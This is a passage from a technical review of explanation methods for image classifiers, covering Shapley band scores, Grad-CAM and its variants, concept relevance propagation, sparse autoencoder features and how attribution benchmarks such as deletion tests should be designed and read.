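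The first network's scores could still be faithful, because they describe which bands that network uses, while retraining measures which bands a new network could learn from. Both networks' Shapley rankings also did clearly better than random orders in deletion and insertion tests on the original networks.

Tahiliani and colleagues measure redundancy with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent signals a set of bands contains. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the bands' correlation matrix, it is

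$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

For two bands with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, so the ratio is $2/(1+r^2)$. It is 2 if the bands are uncorrelated and 1.10 if r = 0.9. Across all 252 sets of five bands, the ratio ranged from 1.35 to 2.62. This range suggests that many sets could work, but the ratio didn't predict which would perform best after retraining.

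Small choices in the analysis also changed the ranking of the bands. For the second network, averaging signed scores over the crops put a red-edge band first, while averaging their absolute values put a near-infrared band first.

Some attribution methods agreed better when a new network was trained on uncorrelated combinations of the bands. For instance, the rank correlation between GradientSHAP and occlusion rose from 0.16 to 0.61. Tahiliani and colleagues conclude that band correlation causes most of the disagreement. However, the correlation between occlusion and sampled Shapley values was already 0.78 on the original bands and barely changed. GradientSHAP also used absolute values and a different baseline, so differences between the methods probably account for some of the disagreement.

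A ranking of channels can help in choosing among them even when the channels are correlated. In *Partial Information Decomposition as a Multi-Contrast 3D MRI Selection Strategy* (2026), a tumour-outlining network with four MRI types had its highest Shapley values for FLAIR (0.336) and T1C (0.258). A network trained on those two kept 98.5% of the full network's average Dice score, a measure of overlap with the marked tumour. *Synthesis-based Imaging-Differentiation Representation Learning for Multi-Sequence 3D/4D MRI* (2023) also found no statistically significant loss with the same two scan types. The other two types may still add some information.

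### Grouping bands

Scoring correlated bands as one unit avoids dividing credit among them arbitrarily. It also avoids some impossible inputs. For example, two of the near-infrared bands in Sentinel-2 satellite images are centred at 842 and 865 nanometres, so removing one and leaving the other can create a spectrum that no real surface would produce.

Physical knowledge can be used to define the groups. Ribeiro and Melquiades (2026), in *Spectral Model eXplainer*, explain models of chemical spectra by expert-defined zones instead of isolated wavelengths. They report that their method is about as faithful as SHAP and two other methods. *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* (2024) instead adds up the Shapley values of individual features for each band. As with pixels, this sum generally differs from the score the group would get if it were treated as a single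 unit.

Grouping bands also reduces the number of runs. Ma and colleagues suggest it for sensors with hundreds of bands, but it would help on EuroSAT too. Combining EuroSAT's 13 bands into five groups (visible, red-edge, near-infrared, shortwave-infrared and atmospheric) leaves 32 subsets per position, so exact SSI scores for 64 positions would take at most 2,048 runs, compared with up to 8,960 for the sampled version.

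The groups should not be so broad that they hide a contrast the network uses. Vegetation's reflectance, for example, rises steeply across the red-edge bands. A network may detect this rise by subtracting one band from the next, which gives the two bands scores of opposite sign. Scoring the group first and then splitting it if it matters would reveal the contrast, but would require a few more runs.

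## Feature-map channels inside the network

The output of a convolutional layer, like an image, is an array of channels by positions. Its channels are called feature-map channels. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, or 100,352 activations per image.

### Scoring by position, by channel or by both

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, treat these activations as a cube that an analyst can slice by position, by channel or into single activations. They estimate the contribution of channel k at position p by multiplying its activation by its gradient:

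$$r^k_p=A^k_p\,g^k_p,\qquad g^k_p=\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial A^k_p}.$$

Summing these products over the channels gives a score for each position, and summing them over the positions gives a score for each channel. The example below has two channels, each covering a 2 by 2 map.

| Position | Channel 1: activation, gradient | Channel 2: activation, gradient | Channel 1 product | Channel 2 product | Position total |
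|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, 3 | 0, −1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Top right | 1, 1 | 3, −1 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 4, −1 | 0, −1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Channel total | | | 9 | −1 | 8 |

Like the separate totals for regions and spectral bands, each set of totals here loses information. The top right's total of −2 doesn't show that channel 1 supports the class there, and channel 1's total of 9 doesn't show that it counts against the class at the bottom right. In a picture of a Labrador, a channel score can show that a floppy-ear detector mattered, but not which part of the picture activated it. The individual products keep all of this information, but there are 100,352 of them, which is too many to read.

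Olah and colleagues found that scores for high-level features were more consistent than scores for the input. They demonstrated their ideas on GoogLeNet, an image classifier they chose because its channels seemed unusually meaningful, so other networks may be harder to interpret. They also smoothed the gradients for the position maps because max-pooling had left a checkerboard pattern in them.

### Grouping activations

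Channels often respond together, so a few groups may describe a picture almost as well as hundreds of channels. To find such groups, Olah and colleagues write the activations as a matrix A with one row per position and one column per channel. They then look for two smaller matrices, without negative entries, whose product is close to A. This is non-negative matrix factorization. With four positions and three channels, an exact case is

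$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4&0\\1&2&0\\0&0&3\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the last matrix is a group. The first group combines channels 1 and 2 in the ratio 1 to 2, and the second contains only channel 3. The columns of the middle matrix show where each group is active, and both are active at the fourth position. A group's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its gradient.

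In practice, factorizations are approximate. Using fewer groups makes them easier to read but leaves more of the activations, and possibly more of the class score, outside every group. The result also depends on what the analyst factorizes. Factorizing the activations favours what the network detected, while factorizing the products of activation and gradient favours what affected the output. Each picture needs its own factorization.

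### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in the paper of that name, gives each channel one weight and then adds up the channels' maps:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in it.
2. Average each channel's gradients over the Z positions to get its weight, $\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_p g^k_p$.
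3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative results to zero:

$$L_p=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k_p\Bigr).$$

4. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture by interpolation.

In the 2 by 2 example, channel 1's gradients are 3, 1, 1 and −1, so its weight is 1. Channel 2's are −1, −1, 1 and −1, so its weight is −0.5. The weighted sums are 4 at the top left, −0.5 at the top right, −1 at the bottom left and 4 at the bottom right. Step 3 turns the two negative values into zeros.

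The method takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it needs far less computation than occlusion. Selvaraju and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses, and the maps showed that the classifier relied on faces and hairstyles. After they retrained it on a more balanced set of pictures, it relied on white coats and stethoscopes and did better on a balanced test set.

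Grad-CAM drops negative values from its maps because they often belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. This supports dropping negative values to outline the object better, but doing so omits evidence against the class, which the network also uses. Captum keeps negative values by default, so its maps can differ from published Grad-CAM maps of the same network.

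### What the averaging discards

Grad-CAM gives the top left and the bottom right of the example the same score because channel 1 is equally active in both places. But the channel's gradient is negative at the bottom right, so more activation there would lower the class score. Averaging the channel's gradients into a single weight of 1 removes this difference. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the general point that a single weight per channel loses the location of the relevance within the channel, and that this information isn't noise.

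Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels, which is the position total in the first table. LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, also keeps a separate weight at every position, but sets negative gradients to zero first:

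$$M_p=\sum_k\max(0,\,g^k_p)\,A^k_p.$$

| Position | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM, negatives set to zero | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods remove the false support at the bottom right and recover the bottom left. Their results differ at the top right, where channel 1 adds 1 and channel 2 subtracts 3. LayerCAM discards the −3 before adding, so it marks a position whose overall effect is negative.

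Averaging also weakens channels that respond in only a few places. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) gives an example with 80 positions and three channels that matter at 15, 4 and 2 of them. The weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the third channel's part of the map is 7.5 times fainter than the first's, although each active position has the same effect on the score. The paper proposes a weighted average of the gradients instead. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that this amounts to dropping the negative gradients before taking an ordinary average.

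In many common networks, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients doesn't change the map at the last convolutional layer. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each channel over all positions and pass the results to one linear layer. Each channel's gradient is therefore the same at every position, and Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. LayerCAM can still differ because it leaves out every channel whose weight is negative.

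The methods give different results in networks without that average, such as VGG. If the activations feed directly into one linear layer, the HiResCAM products add up to the class score, apart from a constant. This guarantee applies to positions in the last feature map but not to pixels, because each activation there depends on a much larger area of the image than the cell it covers.

Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the average. They report that HiResCAM's distance from "the locations the model used" was zero for all 20 classes, while Grad-CAM's was above zero for every class. This follows from the proof, because the reference map is the HiResCAM map. Their chest scans are more informative, because for two lung findings HiResCAM marked the lungs while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. On ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM matched object outlines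 slightly better, with a mean IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. Crowd workers also judged Grad-CAM's maps larger for most classes, so it may cover more of an object than the network used.

Keeping the positions matters most in earlier layers. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects progressively worse in layers closer to the input. An early filter may respond to edges all over the picture, and its response may raise the class score on the dog but lower it on the fence. A single weight for the whole channel can't represent both effects. Jiang and colleagues apply LayerCAM to several layers and merge the maps, so that late layers locate the object roughly and early ones add detail. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that such high-resolution maps can amplify noise if they aren't specific enough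 to the class.

### Where and what: concept relevance propagation

All these methods produce a single map that combines the contributions of hundreds of channels. A map that marks a bird's head doesn't show whether the network responded to the head's colour, its shape or the eye.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate the channels by sending relevance backwards through one of them at a time. At a chosen layer, their method adds a filter to the ordinary propagation rule:

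$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is input i's contribution to unit j, $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions, $R_j$ is the unit's relevance, and $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if j belongs to channel c and 0 otherwise. Below that layer the ordinary rule applies. If the class "dog" has a relevance of 1, of which a fur channel holds 0.5 and an eye channel 0.3, the method gives one map for fur that sums to 0.5 and one for eyes that sums to 0.3.

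These maps show which part of an image a channel's evidence came from. To show what the channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues collect the pictures in which it had the highest relevance for a class and crop them to the relevant part. They select pictures by relevance rather than by activation, which is the usual practice, because a channel can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the prediction.

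For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary map marked mainly the head. The separate maps showed that a channel for dots contributed the most, on the bird's body. A channel for red spots responded to the head and to a red stripe in the tail. The researchers chose the names "dots" and "red spots" by interpreting the example pictures, so another reader might choose different ones.

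In their second case, VGG-16 responded to a watermark on a picture of a safe. They found the channels with the most relevance inside the watermark and set 20 of them to zero, one after another. The channels had helped the prediction but weren't decisive, so the network must also have used other features to recognise the safe. They then searched for other classes that used one of these channels, number 361, and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads, so deleting it to remove the watermark shortcut would also remove good evidence for other classes.

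In the third case, four channels responded to buttons and had partly similar activation maps for a given picture, but their relevance differed. Two channels for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the reverse. Merging channels based on where they are active would have hidden this difference.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. They trained one classifier to use a black border around the picture and another to ignore it, and asked participants whether the border had affected the prediction.

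| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but were the most confident, at about 77%. Those who saw the channel maps rated them the least clear. The study supports the maps and example pictures in combination, but doesn't show how much the maps would have helped alone. Participants also knew which flaw to look for, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

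### Channels with several meanings

A general objection to channel scores is that one channel can respond to several things, so a high score doesn't show which of them mattered. The evidence for whiskers, webs and watermarks in channel 361 is an example, though thin white lines might connect those three. Olah and colleagues found channels in GoogLeNet that respond to things with no obvious connection, such as cats and cars, and they call these channels "poly-semantic". Conversely, Achtibat and colleagues note that a network generally encodes a concept in a set of channels.

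Both problems arise if a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed mix of channels. Suppose a layer has two channels. A car produces activations of 0.6 and 0.8, and a cat produces 1 and 0, so channel 1 responds to both. If the gradient of the "cat" score is 1 for channel 1 and −0.75 for channel 2, the channels' scores for a picture of a car are 0.6 and −0.6. These look like evidence for and against a cat, but they cancel along the car direction, so the car has no effect on the "cat" score.

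*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compares several standard techniques for finding these directions, including principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization, on activations from many pictures. The resulting directions are the same for the whole dataset, unlike groups that an analyst computes for one picture.

Work on vision models in 2025 and 2026 often uses sparse autoencoders for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector a, taken from one position or one transformer token, out of a few active features:

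$$h=\max(0,\,W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d h+b_d.$$

In a common version, training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_m h_m$. The second term pushes most features to zero for any one input. There can be many more features than channels, which principal component analysis doesn't allow, so cats, cars and whiskers can each have a feature even if they share channels. If $d_m$ is column m of $W_d$ and g is the gradient of the class score with respect to a, the feature's score is

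$$h_m\,(d_m\cdot g).$$

This is activation times gradient again, applied to features instead of channels. Summing the scores over features gives a map with one score per position, and summing them over positions gives one score per feature.

The features never rebuild the activations exactly, and the missing part may affect the prediction. Training with a different random seed or number of features can produce a different set. As with channels, someone still has to name each feature from examples. A feature can also rebuild the activations well without affecting the class score, so the test is to remove it and see whether the score changes.

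### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Grad-CAM assumes a grid of positions with channels at each one. A vision transformer has a sequence of tokens instead, so applying Grad-CAM to it requires deciding what to treat as the grid and the channels. Token relevance methods such as AttnLRP avoid this decision by following the transformer's own operations.

In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), Wall, Wang and colleagues examined how researchers adapt Grad-CAM to transformers. In April 2026 they searched for papers that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, and kept those from IEEE Access, NeurIPS and the open archive of the main computer vision conferences. Of about 550 candidates, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer. Most of these did not fully describe the adaptation.

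| Source that the paper gave for its method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM papers about convolutional networks | 101 |
| A transformer adaptation that it followed, or its own justification | 26 |
| A transformer adaptation, without stating that it followed it | 18 |
| Only a software library | 17 |
| None | 13 |

These counts measure citation and justification, which aren't quite the same as reproducibility. A paper that cites only a library may have used the default settings and published its code. The sample also covers only three sources of papers. Still, the 26 papers in the second row used 13 different adaptations, so "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" has no standard meaning.

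The first unstated choice is which layer to use, and where within it to read the activations. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, each with six possible places: the tokens after the first normalisation, the attention weights, the output of each attention head, the tokens after the second normalisation, the output of the feed-forward network, and the block's final output. The classifier usually uses only the class token, so after the last block's attention step, the patch tokens can't affect the class score. Their gradients are zero, and averaging them gives a blank map. Patch tokens read before that step still affect the score, so their gradients give a usable map.

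An analyst can take the channel weights from the class token's gradients instead of averaging gradients over the patches, which fills in the blank map. Suppose the class score is $w\cdot z_{\text{class}}$, where $z_{\text{class}}$ is the class token at the end of the last block. The channel weights are then $w$, and patch $i$ scores $w\cdot z_i$, which is the score the classifier would give if patch $i$'s token replaced the class token. The map now shows how well each patch's token matches $w$ rather than how much it affects the prediction, since changing $z_i$ at that point would leave the prediction unchanged.

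Mistakes in turning tokens back into a grid can put scores in the wrong place. A 224-pixel picture split into 16-pixel patches gives 196 patch tokens and one class token, which normally comes first. The analyst has to drop the class token and arrange the others row by row in a 14 by 14 grid. Dropping the last token by mistake also leaves 196, but shifts every score one cell (16 pixels) to the right, with the last cell of each row wrapping round to the next. Some transformers have other tokens with no place in the picture, such as DeiT's distillation token or the registers described earlier, and these have to be dropped too. Even in a correct grid, a cell's position shows only the token's place in the order, and the token may by then carry information from all over the picture.

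Attention heads can also serve as channels. Each head provides one map of the class token's attention to the patches, so ViT-B/16 has 12 such maps per block. Using token activations instead gives 768 channels. Attention weights describe where the class token took information from, while token activations describe what the patches contained. The result also depends on whether negative values are removed before or after adding the channels. If two heads contribute 3 and −2 to a patch, adding first gives 1, and removing negative values first gives 3.

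Wall and colleagues computed the variants for one photograph of a terrier. Some maps marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 possible maps. Combining 12 blocks, six places and two kinds of weight gives 144, and plain attention in each block brings the total to 156. With so many to choose from, a researcher can pick the most convincing one, knowingly or not. Comparing maps of one photograph can't show which is most faithful, because a plausible map may still misrepresent the network.

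In models that combine images with text, each word can have its own map, so there is also a choice of which word's map to show. The output of a cross-attention step that adds image information to the words can't be displayed as a grid of patches, because it has one row per word. Wall and colleagues found 54 papers on models that combine images with text.

The missing details also affect comparisons between methods. For example, Grad-CAM performed poorly on a vision transformer in experiments by Chockler and colleagues, but that result applies to only one adaptation of the method, and a different choice of layer or tokens could have changed it considerably.

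## Testing an explanation at its own granularity

Comparisons between methods also depend on the size of their units. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, Grad-CAM usually scores 49 cells, LIME about 60 superpixels and integrated gradients 50,176 pixels. A deletion test removes pixels in the order given by each map, and the area under the resulting curve depends on the size of the units as well as their scores.

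### Why raw deletion scores aren't comparable

The step size alone can change the area under the curve. Suppose the class probability falls steadily from 0.9 to 0 over the first 5% of the pixels. With steps of 1%, the area is 0.0225. With steps of 10%, the curve is a straight line from 0.9 to 0 over the first 10% of the pixels, so the area for the same ranking is 0.045.

Equal steps can also be far too large. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of gigapixel images, notes that the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of the picture. The first of 100 equal steps removes 1% of the picture, more than a hundred times that area. The paper therefore adds a deletion test on a logarithmic scale.

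All the pixels in a superpixel have the same score, so a test that removes pixels in order of score needs a rule for breaking ties. If a superpixel has 2,000 pixels and each step removes 500, removing them row by row clears the superpixel in four bands, while removing them at random leaves holes scattered across it. The two rules can give different curves for the same scores.

Deleting scattered pixels can disrupt a prediction without removing much evidence. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random removal to a deletion test and found that the output fell both because the deleted pixels carried information and because they were isolated. In a similar test in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the output fell by far the fastest at first with integrated gradients, but the fall then stalled. The review connects this to adversarial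 examples, which are small changes that mislead a network, and reports that occlusion and relevance propagation avoid them.

The number of regions affects which method ranks highest. Blücher and colleagues compared each ranking of methods from their 40 set-ups with the most common ranking. When they removed the most influential regions first, the agreement had a correlation of 0.57 with both the number of superpixels and the fill, and 0.23 with the choice of network. Fills have no natural order, so they tried every order and kept the highest correlation, which biases the fill's figure upward. In set-ups where random removal quickly destroyed the prediction, a random ranking of regions consistently beat established methods.

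Region size also changes how much a fill removes. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment with its own mean colour hides less as the segments become smaller and more uniform. If a segment is a single pixel, the mean is that pixel's own colour, so the fill changes nothing.

### A common grid

A fairer test converts every map to the same cells before removing anything:

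1. Choose a grid that doesn't depend on any of the maps, such as 14 by 14 cells of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Spread each unit's score evenly over its pixels, then add up the signed scores in each cell.
3. Remove the same number of cells at each step, with the same fill and the same model output for every method.
4. Run the test with the highest-scoring cells first and again with the lowest-scoring cells first.
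5. As a control, shuffle each map's scores among its original units and repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.

For example, if a superpixel has 1,000 pixels and a score of 0.5, each pixel gets 0.0005, and a cell containing 200 of those pixels gets 0.1 from that superpixel. Because the cells have equal areas, they rank the same whether their pixel scores are added or averaged, and large regions gain no advantage from their size.

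Testing on a 7 by 7 grid compares Grad-CAM fairly with finer methods, but the results don't reflect the extra detail those methods provide. It is therefore best to run the test on a finer grid as well, breaking ties at random and averaging the results over several orders.

The random control has to use the same units as the explanation method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared maps with a random order of single pixels. On the WM-811K dataset, Grad-CAM's deletion AUC (lower is better) was 0.486 for a ResNet and 0.544 for a DenseNet, compared with 0.498 and 0.508 for random pixels. The paper concludes that the marked pixels carry negligible signal beyond chance. But removing random single pixels leaves scattered holes, which can damage a prediction faster than removing Grad-CAM's compact blobs, so a random order of Grad-CAM's cells would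 be a fairer control. Attention rollout had the same disadvantage and still scored 0.221, compared with 0.480 for random pixels.

Random controls can also test one part of a method. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* started its step-by-step search from random sets of superpixels. This lowered the insertion AUC from 0.839 to about 0.826, so TRACE's advantage doesn't come merely from fixing the first few regions in advance.

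Even when methods are compared on common units, the test can favor a method that computed its scores on those units. Blücher and colleagues averaged pixel scores within 25 superpixels and compared them with Shapley values by symmetric relevance gain. Shapley values scored 0.47, relevance propagation 0.35, plain gradients 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. Shapley values still scored 0.40 when their fill differed from the test's. But they were computed on the same 25 superpixels used in the test, and a test on different regions would show how much that helped.

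In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) delete each square patch on its own rather than cumulatively. They record how far the class logit falls each time, then compute the rank correlation between these falls and the summed scores in each patch. If four patches cause falls of 4, 2, 1 and 0 and have scores of 3, 5, 1 and 0, only the top two are out of order, and the correlation is 0.8. The correlation stays the same if the network's confidence changes but the order of the falls doesn't, so it can be used to compare networks.

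The network is first fine-tuned on pictures, half of which have one random patch blanked out, so that it becomes familiar with the gaps. The patch is chosen independently of the picture, so the masks can't reveal the class. For ResNet-50, fine-tuning raised accuracy on pictures missing the patch whose removal did the most damage from 41.9% to 54.0%, which suggests that part of the original drop occurred because the blank was unfamiliar. Accuracy on intact pictures rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. The methods ranked similarly with 16 and 64 patches, and signed scores often did better than absolute ones.

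The weakness of this test is that it scores explanations against an occlusion map. Occluding the same patches with the same fill would automatically earn a perfect score, while Shapley values can score lower because they give credit to redundant evidence. Hesse and colleagues accept this limit on the grounds that any simple explanation has to approximate the network somehow.

### Methods that optimise the test

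A good deletion score is weaker evidence for a method that was trained to optimise it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) trains a second network, Ra-NEM, to rank pixels by optimising the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Averaged over four classifiers, its insertion AUC minus deletion AUC was 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. On a ConvNeXt, it beat RISE by 0.20 when zeros replaced the missing pixels and by 0.06 when blur did, although the order of the three methods stayed the same.

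*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) cites earlier work showing that such optimisation can find removal orders that change the prediction most without reflecting how the model works. Ra-NEM also trains on the fills used in the comparison (zeros, blur and noise), so a fill left out of its training would be a stronger test.

Møller and colleagues also derive that insertion and deletion areas determine each other if both tests use the same fill. This follows only because their deletion formula keeps the highest-ranked pixels. The usual deletion test removes those pixels, so it runs the network on different pictures. If a picture contains two copies of the evidence, insertion succeeds after restoring one copy, but deletion has to remove both.

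### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks, with the same 1,000 ImageNet-S pictures and the same test settings throughout. The networks were one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven transformers or hybrids. They measured five things:

- Faithfulness: how well scores match changes in the output when the test alters some pixels.
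- Localisation: whether the map's peak lies in the object's bounding box (the pointing game), and what share of the map's total score lies inside its exact outline.
- Robustness: how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly.
- Sparseness: how concentrated the scores are.
- Cost: the time per explanation.

The table gives localisation results for three methods, with the bounding-box score first and the outline score second. VarGrad uses the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

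| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.98 / 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.76 / 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.88 / 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.68 / 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.54 |
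| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Random map | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

Bounding-box scores saturate because the boxes are large, covering 59% of the picture on average. Eight of the 11 methods that work on ResNet-50 score at least 0.92 on this measure. A score of 1.00 shows only that the peak always fell inside the box. The boxes are also usually central, so a dot in the middle of every picture would be a stricter control than a randomly placed one.

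The methods' bounding-box rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 between networks, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings transfer only weakly. Saturation explains some of this, because tiny differences decide many of the ranks on ResNet-50. For the six methods with outline scores, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.82 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but −0.09 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. For these six, switching from a convolutional network to a standard transformer therefore changed the ranking much less than switching to EfficientViT.

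EfficientViT uses linear attention, which mixes information from the whole picture at every position. Its last feature map varied about half as much across positions as Swin-B's, and Grad-CAM's peak often missed the object. Both localisation tests show this failure, but they give conflicting results for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16, which the paper describes as a collapse. Its peaks fell in the box less often than random ones, yet its outline score was the second highest of the six.

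The faithfulness results are harder to interpret. One test correlated scores with output changes over 20 runs, each altering 224 features, less than half a percent of the picture. Correlations between twenty unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is what the benchmark found for single pictures. The paper compares its averages with this spread and describes the measure as noise. But independent noise averaged over 1,000 pictures would rarely be more than 0.02 from zero, and some averages reached −0.072 and 0.085. The non-significant result across networks (p = 0.57) means no method was consistently ahead. The benchmark also took absolute values of all the maps beforehand, which removed the difference between evidence for and against the class.

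Sparseness depends partly on resolution. A map made of a few large regions can look more concentrated than a pixel map without being more selective, and LIME was the sparsest method. Some of the short running times also look unreliable. SmoothGrad averages many gradients, yet its reported time was 20.9 milliseconds, compared with 31.9 for a plain gradient.

### The 7 by 7 grid

In several of these networks, including Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, the last feature map has 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM enlarges it 32 times in each direction to cover the 224-by-224-pixel image, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Interpolation blends neighbouring cells into 50,176 smoothly varying values but adds no measurements to the original 49. Nishankar and colleagues show that the square blocks in these maps line up with the cells.

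This limits the outline score even for a good map. The average object covers 18% of the picture, about the area of a square 95 pixels wide. Unless such a square lines up with the grid, it touches 4 by 4 cells, which cover 128 by 128 pixels. A map that marked exactly those cells would have (95/128)², or 55%, of its total score on the object. Weighting each cell by how much of it the object fills would raise this to roughly 70% or more.

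Grad-CAM scores between 0.43 and 0.60 on these three networks. Nishankar and colleagues correctly take such values to mean that about half of the map's energy lies outside the object, but the coarse grid could account for much of that energy.

### Overlap is a different question

An overlap score can't show whether a map is faithful. The earlier classifier recognises huskies only by the snow, so a faithful map scores 0 for overlap with the dog's outline. If the dog covers 30% of the picture, a random map scores 0.30, and a map that wrongly marks the dog scores 1.

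The same ambiguity affects Grad-CAM's low score on EfficientViT-B2. The map may be wrong, or the network may use the background. VarGrad marks the object more on the same network, which suggests but doesn't prove that Grad-CAM's map is wrong. Covering the object and the region Grad-CAM marks, one at a time, would show which affects the prediction more.

### Tests with a known answer

Artificial pictures let researchers set or measure the right answer. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generate cartoon-like birds made of meaningful units, the body parts, and can remove one part without leaving a grey hole in the picture. Comparing the network's output with and without a wing measures how much the wing matters, and a map should rank the parts by these measurements. In their 2024 comparison of test protocols, Hesse and colleagues list the lack of natural pictures as FunnyBirds'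 one shortcoming.

CLEVR-XAI pairs computer-generated scenes with questions, such as what colour an object is. It checks explanations against the outlines of the objects that the question concerns. A comparison of ten explanation methods on this benchmark contradicted some earlier rankings. XAI-TRIS hides small block shapes in noise, and popular methods often did no better at finding them than random scores or an edge detector.

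Knowing where the class information lies doesn't always reveal what the network uses. Suppose one pixel contains signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. A good classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it depends on the noise pixel even though that pixel carries no class information by itself. A faithful map therefore marks the noise pixel, and scores worse if the ground truth includes only the signal pixel. It is safer to determine what the model uses by changing the input, as FunnyBirds does, or to build the model by hand, as in the linear test of ShapBPT.

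### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed another check in 2018, which replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, usually starting from the output, and recomputes the map. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, their main result was that visually appealing maps can fail to reflect the model's parameters or the data. Guided backpropagation, which did well on the synthetic tumours described earlier, was one of the methods that failed.

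Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence, since fresh random noise passes too. Møller and colleagues conclude that Ra-NEM doesn't just outline the object, because its maps for the original and randomised networks had an average rank correlation of only 0.051. But Ra-NEM works from the classifier's internal features. A network trained to outline objects from those features would also fail to outline them once the features became random, so it would pass too.

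The size of chance correlations also depends on the number of units. For two unrelated maps, the rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.14 with 49 units and 0.07 with 196, so a correlation of 0.2 between two 7 by 7 maps could easily arise by chance. Enlarging both maps to 50,176 pixels before comparing them makes the same value look highly significant, although there are still only 49 measurements.

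### Retraining after removal

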